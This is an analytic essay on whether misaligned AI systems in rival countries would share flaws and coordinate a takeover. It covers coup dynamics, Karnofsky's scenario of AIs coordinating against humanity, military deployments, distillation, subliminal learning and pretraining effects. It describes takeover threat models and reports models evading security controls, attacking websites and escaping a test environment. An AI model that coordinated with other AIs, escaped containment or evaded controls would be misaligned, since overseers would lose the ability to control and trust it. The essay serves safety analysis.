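# Correlated misalignment across AI systems deployed in many countries

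## Why seizing one state is not seizing the world, and the reply that AI is already in all of them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment is correlated when it tends to occur in many systems together because they share a cause. The subject comes up chiefly in the debate on AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems could gain control over human affairs and hold it against human resistance. Writers on takeover often compare it with a coup d'état, but a coup captures only one state, and there are nearly two hundred. One reply is that misaligned AI could already be at work inside every major state and laboratory. The strength of this reply depends on how correlated misalignment would be across rival countries' AI systems, and on what those systems would then do.

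### How a small group captures a state

People who study AI takeover are interested in coups because a group can win one while being far too small to win a battle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a few people might use advanced AI to take over a country, gives three examples. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967. In Ghana, ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup.

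*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects everyone else to choose, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. Soldiers do not want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess who will win, which is mostly a guess about what other soldiers will do.

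In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson describes the steps of a coup. Beforehand, many officers may dislike the government, but each expects the others to defend it, so none of them acts. The plotters seize a radio station and a few prominent buildings and announce that the senior generals are with them. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, it begins to look true. An officer who prefers the old government cannot safely ask his colleagues what they think, because the question would mark him as an opponent of what may be the new regime. He assumes they have accepted it and obeys, which gives other officers more reason to obey too. Some plotters do all this in a single meeting, where they tell the top commanders that everyone present has agreed to the coup and nobody objects. A tenth of an army can therefore prevail over a majority that would rather have resisted, as long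 as the members of that majority don't find out that they agree.

The same reasoning applies to machines that do soldiers' work. Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10% of a country's AI systems could be enough for a coup, if the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. His report with colleagues is mostly about human plotters, but it also covers people who attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear to obey them. Such a coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. Davidson also gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back when too much of society had stopped cooperating. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refuse, which would remove a limit that has undone past coups.

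### The scaling objection

The pressure that makes soldiers obey a coup does not extend across borders. A soldier in the capital obeys the person on the radio claiming power because that person may soon command the men who could arrest him. An officer in Beijing or Delhi who hears that someone new controls Washington is under no such pressure. His own superiors will punish him if he defects, and they will treat the news as a reason to raise the alert level. The scaling objection is that seizing one state does not show how anyone could subdue all of humanity, since other states would remain and respond.

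The strongest form of the objection concerns other states' ability and motive to resist, as well as their number. Nine states have nuclear weapons, each under its own chain of command, and several keep part of their arsenal on submarines at sea, where it would survive the loss of the capital. The major powers also spend a great deal on watching one another. If someone seized a large state, its rivals would have reason to resist even if they had never thought about AI, because they would see that a large and possibly hostile force had changed hands. An internal coup relies on bystanders who would rather stay out of trouble, whereas foreign states are already organised, armed and suspicious.

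The history of coups supports the objection, up to a point. Davidson and colleagues count Gabon as a success and date it to 1963, but the coup took place in February 1964, and French troops put President M'ba back in office within about two days. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on national television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Nigerian forces and troops from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, came to the government's aid, and the coup failed. After the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS set an ultimatum and authorised an intervention but took no military action. It lifted its sanctions in February 2024 with the deposed president still under house arrest. Outside states can reverse a seizure of power, but they do not always try. These were also small countries. Nobody could send troops into a nuclear-armed state as France did in Gabon, so its rivals would have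 to rely on deterrence, isolation or direct attack.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that whoever seized the country at the frontier of AI development might go on to dominate the rest, by preventing others from building powerful AI, by developing weapons that shift the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or by sustaining faster economic growth than everyone else. They also concede that if the coup leaders held only one state, outside powers could stop them from making their rule permanent. Dominating other countries this way requires a very large lead, and rivals who see it growing but fail to act in time.

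### The many-states reply

The many-states reply holds that misaligned AI could already be inside every major state and every frontier developer (an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability), so the argument does not depend on the lead or on the seizure of any single state. If so, no outside power could intervene, because the armies and ministries that would respond depend on AI systems that are also misaligned.

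The best-known argument of this kind is in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), which argues that AI could overpower people without being much cleverer than them, because it could outnumber them. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 someone trains a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He assumes, with figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy runs on 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, since the copies could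 earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky expects people to spread such systems through the whole economy, with some of them operating robots and weapons, because that is profitable. In his scenario, the systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. Then a group of them secures what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without fear of shutdown, perhaps through human allies or a deal with a government. The headquarters might become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Once it is ready to attack, AI systems around the world coordinate with it. People could switch off the ones they caught, but they would lose much of the use of their own servers and machines.

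Karnofsky also takes up the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would protect everyone. He answers that a balance among human owners gives no protection if the AI systems have goals different from ours and side with one another. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AIs against that of the humans. This is the many-states reply, and it assumes that the systems coordinate. Karnofsky openly asks readers to grant this in order to see what would follow. He adds in a footnote, "I don't go into detail about how AIs might coordinate with each other", and mentions email as one of many options. That is fair in an essay about whether AI could win, but it leaves open whether systems built by countries that distrust each other would ever be on the same side.

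*Trajectories to 2036*, a 2022 essay responding to Karnofsky, objects to setting "all HLAIs" (human-level AIs) against "all humans" without asking who owns the systems and what their owners fear. Its deliberately crude model has two actors, the United States and China, each of which regards the other's sole possession of human-level AI as close to a threat to its existence. Security services may therefore set the priorities of AI research, and perhaps even choose the designs and training data. If both countries develop human-level AI at about the same time, the result is what the essay calls a "Two Clan World", with two large populations of AI systems, each controlled by its own state.

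It is hard to know how alike the two designs would be, because they might mix stolen and home-grown parts. If the systems keep learning while they work, they may become less alike. Training in a militarised setting might also bias them against the other side. The essay reports no solid argument either way on whether the clans would coordinate with each other. It gives no probabilities, on the grounds that there is no rigorous way to produce them.

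The same criticism also weakens the assumption that humans would be united. *Trajectories to 2036* describes how military planners might be tempted to give a misaligned system in an enemy's country resources or a safe place to operate, because this would probably wreck the enemy's AI programme, while the risk of a general catastrophe looks remote and theoretical. Rivalry between states may make it harder for AI systems to combine, but it may also give some of them human allies, and the scaling objection depends on those same humans resisting.

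### Five claims inside the reply

The many-states reply sounds like one idea, but it needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems hold important positions in enough states.
2. Those systems are misaligned together.
3. Their goals are shared, or at least compatible.
4. They cooperate with one another rather than fight.
5. They act before unaffected states can respond.

A state is unaffected if its important AI systems are not misaligned, or if it does not depend on AI enough for AI to disable it. The reply holds only if all five claims are true, so doubts about them compound. As an illustration, if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 33% chance of being true. At 90% each, the chance would be about 59%. One cause may also support several claims at once, since nearly identical systems are more likely to be misaligned together and may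 also predict each other more easily.

"Enough states" means only the states that could undo a takeover, above all the nuclear powers and the countries that can build advanced AI themselves. Within those states, AI matters here only where it could give someone control over the state. A system that runs military communications might do that, but a chatbot that drafts letters for a tourism ministry would not. If a nuclear power keeps AI out of roles that could give such control, the scaling objection still holds for that country.

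The reply also depends on misalignment being correlated across countries. If the systems in one country were misaligned and those in the next were aligned, the second country would have capable AI to help it meet the threat. Systems could share a flaw in two broad ways. Two countries might run the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, since anyone who holds them can run or alter a copy. Or they might train separate models in similar ways, particularly in post-training, the later stages that shape a general model's conduct, character and skill at tasks. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger expects the first highly capable systems to be so similar that they will be either all aligned or all misaligned.

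Two AI systems with the same flaw would not necessarily be on the same side, because "the same goal" can mean two things. An indexical goal refers to its holder, like "that I keep running". An impersonal goal describes a state of the world without mentioning its holder. Two passengers who each think "I want the window seat" are in conflict, while two who both want the train to arrive on time are not. If misaligned systems in rival states each wanted control for themselves, one system's success would be a defeat for the others, so a takeover in one country would threaten the AI systems in other countries as well as the people there.

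Systems with compatible goals would still have to act together. They would need to find each other across hostile networks and trust each other's promises, without any of them alerting its human overseers. Bargaining could make up for some differences in goals, so the reply does not require their goals to be fully compatible. If the systems fail to cooperate, their bids for power would be separate, and each would face opposition from the other states and the AI systems inside them. *Trajectories to 2036* points out that people could still be collateral damage in a conflict among AI systems, but that danger is different from a joint takeover and needs a separate argument.

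Timing matters because even if the other four claims are all true, a few capable states could remain unaffected. Plotters in a single capital need to keep the rest of one army confused for perhaps a day. A takeover through many states would have to keep every unaffected state with serious weapons confused or paralysed for as long as that state could still do decisive damage to the data centres and power supplies that the AI systems run on.

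## Which governments, armies and laboratories run which AI systems

The first claim in the many-states reply is that AI systems hold important positions in enough states. By late 2026, ministries and armed forces on several continents use general-purpose models. Much less is public about what those models control. Armies keep some of this information secret, and many of the systems control very little.

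### Who trains the models

Almost all of the leading models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts the models its compilers call notable. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives the 2025 totals as 50 for the United States, 31 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The Next Web (2026) gives China's total as 30, up from 15 the previous year. On either figure, the United States and China produced about nine in ten of the models from these six countries.

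Frontier developers are harder to count than notable models, because there is no agreed standard for how close to the best a developer must be. Lists of American frontier developers usually include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. For China, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and one could add Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That makes about a dozen organisations if the count includes Chinese developers whose models match the test scores of American models from six and a half months earlier. A stricter definition would leave only American developers. The gap may already be smaller in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's select committee on China, argues that a six-month American lead can no longer be assumed in cybersecurity.

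Roughly 190 other states use models from these two countries, use weaker models of their own, or keep advanced AI out of important work. The number of developers whose systems would have to be misaligned is therefore far smaller than the number of states.

### Three ways to depend on a model

A government can buy access to a foreign company's model. The model usually runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can change it or end the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. A government can instead ask for a copy that runs inside its own secure network. The supplier then has less power to cut off access, but the government still depends on the supplier for new versions.

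Customers can also take a long time to stop using a supplier's models. In early 2026 the American defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the department's actions "illegal and baseless". *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, nevertheless said Claude would be gone by the end of September. On that schedule, removing one supplier's models will take the world's best-funded military more than half a year.

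A state can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The original developer then cannot alter that copy or switch it off. The state can adapt the model, cut it off from the internet and keep it for as long as it likes, but it has no right to the next version. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

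Those copies are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that use DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). To remove the other companies' products, an agency has to know which ones use DeepSeek. A government could therefore depend on a rival's model, and be exposed to its flaws, without knowing it.

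Finally, a state can rely on models from its own developers and use its own laws to demand an update or a shutdown. Few states have this option, and those that do mostly depend on private companies with their own views, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. Domestic models also have foreign inputs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. That help includes chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

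### What governments and armies use them for

The American deployment is the best documented. In December 2025 the defence department announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, and on 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Vincent reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT handles planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. More than 1.7 million people have used the portal, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*, which cites the department's figures.

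Less is publicly known about classified AI systems. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The Pentagon's classified networks now run tools based on these prototypes. Many of the papers are heavily redacted, so it is unclear how much any tool can do without a person's approval. Yeniçağ reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Grok speeds up the analysis of munitions and targets in military operations. Such analysis is close to the choice of what to strike, although Stanley was not describing the release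 of weapons.

The evidence for China consists mostly of procurement requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. These include requests for tools to predict political tension and social unrest, tools to help with targeting, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The collection could understate the PLA's use of AI because it leaves out classified purchases, or overstate it because a request does not show that anyone delivered the product.

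More recent notices name particular models. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the congressional investigators found a January 2026 notice seeking servers to support development with Qwen and DeepSeek on an "intelligent command information system". A May notice required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. A July notice sought DeepSeek on a cyber range, a network where personnel practise attacks. The investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

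Some Chinese military use of AI has gone beyond procurement requests. The Independent reports that a general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command authorised a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data stored on local servers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools and reports that some pilots have begun. Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Chinese cities and ports also adopted DeepSeek within two months of the release of its R1 model, although the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes shortages of computing power and energy that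 held many places back.

France's armed forces ministry depends on both open-weight models and a contract with a French developer, Mistral. Since December 2024 it has run GenIAl, a platform with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, on its own infrastructure. The platform uses open-weight models that staff replace regularly, and it passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. In December 2025 the ministry also signed a framework agreement with Mistral, whose models will run on French infrastructure. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* reports that the agreement lasts three years and could include tasks such as transcription, translation and document analysis.

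Some of the French plans go well beyond work on documents. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic military unit, among the uses of the Mistral partnership. A model that directed robots would act as well as advise, but how much freedom it would have is not public. Mistral is also part of Arcadia, a planned command-and-control system. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), Arcadia failed to win European funding because it looked too French.

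Israel and Ukraine have used AI in combat, mostly in specialised systems. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. Neither is a general-purpose model like ChatGPT or DeepSeek. They matter to the many-states reply mainly because a general-purpose model could later take over their work or feed them false information.

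Humphrey, a set of tools for British civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the *Guardian* reported in 2025. The tools sort replies to public consultations and take minutes, among other tasks. Stanford HAI counted about $1.6 billion in British public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, the most in Europe, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The British government has also promised its forces a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

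India has been more cautious in some places. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the finance ministry had told staff to avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work because of the risk to confidential documents. Indian officers have said that AI tools helped them combine intelligence during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, but the claim rests on their own account. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's app for government services uses OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, and a state research institute develops its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. The Emirati armed forces disclose little about the models they use.

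### Where AI could disable a state

The number of users is a poor measure of a system's power. A misaligned drafting assistant used across a whole ministry could write misleading memos and perhaps leak files, whereas a misaligned system that passes orders to military units could do far more harm with only a few dozen users.

Probasco and colleagues explain that Chinese military doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by striking critical points such as communications, sensors, and command and control. For a takeover of a whole state, the critical points would also include power grids, the computing centres where AI runs, and the advice that reaches leaders.

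AI has gone furthest in military command, where it mostly gives advice. That advice can carry a good deal of power when the people receiving it have no time to check it. An officer with 20 seconds to review a recommendation is still formally in charge, but the system has largely determined the decision. AI appears to be further from controlling nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, although neither country lets outsiders verify this. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* lists the Atomic Energy Commission among the bodies that may use Mistral's models. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads but doesn't decide when to launch them, so one could easily overstate the danger of the agreement.

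AI systems that advise leaders may matter more than their modest role suggests. According to research described by The Decoder, China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm them, and they want AI partly to make up for this. The PLA has asked for systems that follow world events and support strategic decisions. Even without commanding any soldiers, a system that supplied a government with information during a crisis could shape officials' beliefs, much as coup plotters do with a radio broadcast. So far there is evidence of demand for such systems in China, but little evidence that any leader relies on one.

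There is less public evidence about communications and power. The PLA has sought a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable links between units, which would put AI into military communications if it were built. The House Homeland Security Committee's chairmen want Chinese models kept out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but this precaution does not show that such models run any part of the electricity grid. In December 2025 American, Australian and other security agencies advised operators of industrial equipment not to let language models make safety decisions.

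Data centres are unusual because AI systems already run inside them. The Next Web reports that the United States has 5,427 of them. A model running in one normally has no authority over the building, the power supply or the other software there. But a list of official deployments shows only the access that people meant to grant, and models have sometimes gone beyond it. Ding and Anderson report that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 did not go on to attack other companies' sites.

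Other people's AI systems can also affect a state that keeps AI out of its own government and command posts. Hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson. People directed those attacks, however, and breaking into a bank or an office gives an attacker far less power than controlling an army.

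The public record supports only part of the first claim for the states that could undo a takeover. The American and French defence ministries use general-purpose models widely. China's military uses them in at least one hospital and has tried to buy them for command and cyber work. The evidence from Britain and India mostly concerns civilian offices, and much less is public about Russia, Pakistan and North Korea. Some armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, but no public evidence shows that a general-purpose model has independent authority over a nuclear arsenal, a national power grid or the command of an army.

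## How AI systems built in rival countries could share a flaw

Suppose general-purpose models do gain that kind of authority in the governments of several countries. Some would come from developers in countries that are enemies. Any misalignment these models shared would be unplanned, and would have to come from something common to the way developers built them.

### Why a rival might copy the method

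In 2020, Evan Hubinger gave his reasons for expecting AI systems to be similar to one another, most of them economic. Training a system costs far more than running it, as in Karnofsky's scenario, so an organisation that has trained one highly capable system will adapt copies of it to different jobs instead of training a new model for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to train their own.

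Some states will refuse to buy a rival's AI because they do not trust it with their secrets or their defence. Hubinger expects such a state to build its own system in almost exactly the way the first developer did, because a failed training run would waste a great deal of money and time, and the rival's method has already worked. By copying that method, the state could reproduce a flaw in the rival's system without ever using the system itself. Hubinger adds that developers will use early systems to help build later ones, which would tend to preserve whatever character the early ones had. More reckless developers will eventually be able to afford a system as good as the first, but by then the leading systems will be well ahead of theirs.

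Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it matters in what respect the systems are alike. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but different data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular work. He thought that alignment depends heavily on this later training, so two models with the same design could differ in alignment. Shah still expected most systems to be about equally aligned, because people would work hard to make them safe. On this view, that shared effort makes a world of aligned systems more likely, so it does not support the many-states reply.

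Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do every task its owner needs, because further training then mostly changes which task the model does, not its underlying aims. When Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, Hubinger said that his view depended on future models having fairly coherent aims, and that he was unsure they would. Developers now use much more computing power for post-training than they did in 2020, so the differences Shah had in mind could be larger, though developers also copy one another's post-training methods, which makes their models more alike.

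Another critic asked whether a second developer might copy the capability but skimp on the safety work. If a model can do its job without that work, a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to skimp. Hubinger thought this unlikely, since everyone who builds an AI system wants it to do what they intend, and the easiest way to achieve that is to copy the safety method along with the rest. That assumes the second developer can see the safety method and thinks it worth the effort. Skimping produces a joint failure only if the first developer's careful safety work has failed too. Otherwise, the first developer's country is an unaffected state, and the many-states reply fails.

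### Copies of the same weights

Two states that run the same weights have the same flaws, including any that appear only in rare situations that neither state thought to test. A state can get a rival's weights by downloading an open-weight model or by stealing a closed one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive at one byte each. Running such a model is harder than copying it. Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, says the company does not install K3 on customers' own machines because of its size, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. The largest open-weight models may therefore reach fewer governments than the smaller ones.

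A government that adapts its copy of a model will change some of the model's behavior, but it might not remove a flaw it doesn't know about. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models given further training drifted back towards behavior they had learned at the start. The flaws in the copy and in the original developer's models also become less alike over time, as the developer trains new versions with new flaws and perhaps without some of the old ones.

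### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation copies a model's answers instead of its weights, and a developer needs only an account to do it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts.

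| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe wording |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic bases the February claims on internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the developers it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China.

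The Chinese replies mostly defend the practice. In September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused the four developers in the table, as well as StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), of industrial-scale distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. In June the same newspaper reported that Alibaba had not answered its request for comment (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

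In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, disputed this, replying that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joking that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Huang credits K3's performance to Moonshot's own designs, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way to handle long texts. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

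None of this settles whether K3 was distilled from Claude. Two weeks is too short to build a model around Fable's answers, but it might be long enough to use some of them in the last stage of training. Earlier Claude models had also been available for much longer. K3 could also have picked up Claude's name from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. And a company that invents a new architecture can still distil another company's model.

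The best evidence that Chinese models have been trained on the outputs of American ones comes from Chinese researchers' publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. An American official told Reuters that this practice, called distillation, was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

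A student model could pick up a flaw from its teacher by learning to imitate the teacher's bad answers. It could also pick one up if the teacher grades its answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a reward model, the component that scores a model's attempts during training. If the grader gave high marks to confident but false answers, the student would learn to produce them, even if the grader would never write such answers itself.

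But the student's developer chooses what to ask for. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would learn to avoid those subjects. If so, an American model's answers would have helped make a Chinese model behave differently from the American one. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This fits the worry about skimping, but a missing safeguard is different from misalignment, because a model that helps its user build a weapon may be doing what its developer and user want.

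A developer can keep distilling a rival's newest models, whereas a stolen copy stays fixed at one version. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Flaws could also pass from Chinese models to American ones. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

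### Traits hidden in harmless data

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs could pick up a flaw from them even after removing everything that looks wrong. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

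Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the filtered output gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none, and students of ordinary teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

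However, the effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, numbers generated by one of OpenAI's small models had no effect on Qwen. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, but they apparently began training from the same initial weights.

A little mathematics shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and that the teacher's training then shifts its weights by a small amount *d*. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly *Jd*. If the student trains to close that gap, its own weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

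*d* · *JᵀJd* = ‖*Jd*‖²

which is a square and so can never be negative. The student either moves towards the teacher or stays level with it, whatever the training text is about. If the two models start from different weights, the same *J* no longer describes both, and the guarantee disappears.

Claude, Kimi and Qwen come from different developers and, as far as outsiders know, from different base models. On this evidence, a Chinese model distilled from Claude could pick up flaws that are visible in Claude's answers but would be unlikely to pick up hidden ones. Hidden flaws could spread if both sides build on the same open-weight model, for instance if two governments adapt the same version of DeepSeek and one trains its copy on text generated by the other's copy.

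### The same web text

Nearly every developer begins with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. That text includes a lot of material, some of it science fiction and some safety research, about AI systems that lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. If models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, those built in rival countries could learn the same bad behavior even if their developers have no contact.

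Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-weight language model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One version got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

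| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions are the fairer test, because the synthetic documents covered the same situations as the main questions but not the held-out ones. On those, the extra stories about bad AI made no difference. Removing all AI discussion nearly halved the rate of misaligned choices, which suggests that ordinary web text pushes models toward misalignment. But a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to indifferent and far from showing a consistent tendency to deceive.

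The four models then went through identical post-training, but the early influence lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra stories about good AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away when a model has a clear concept of it.

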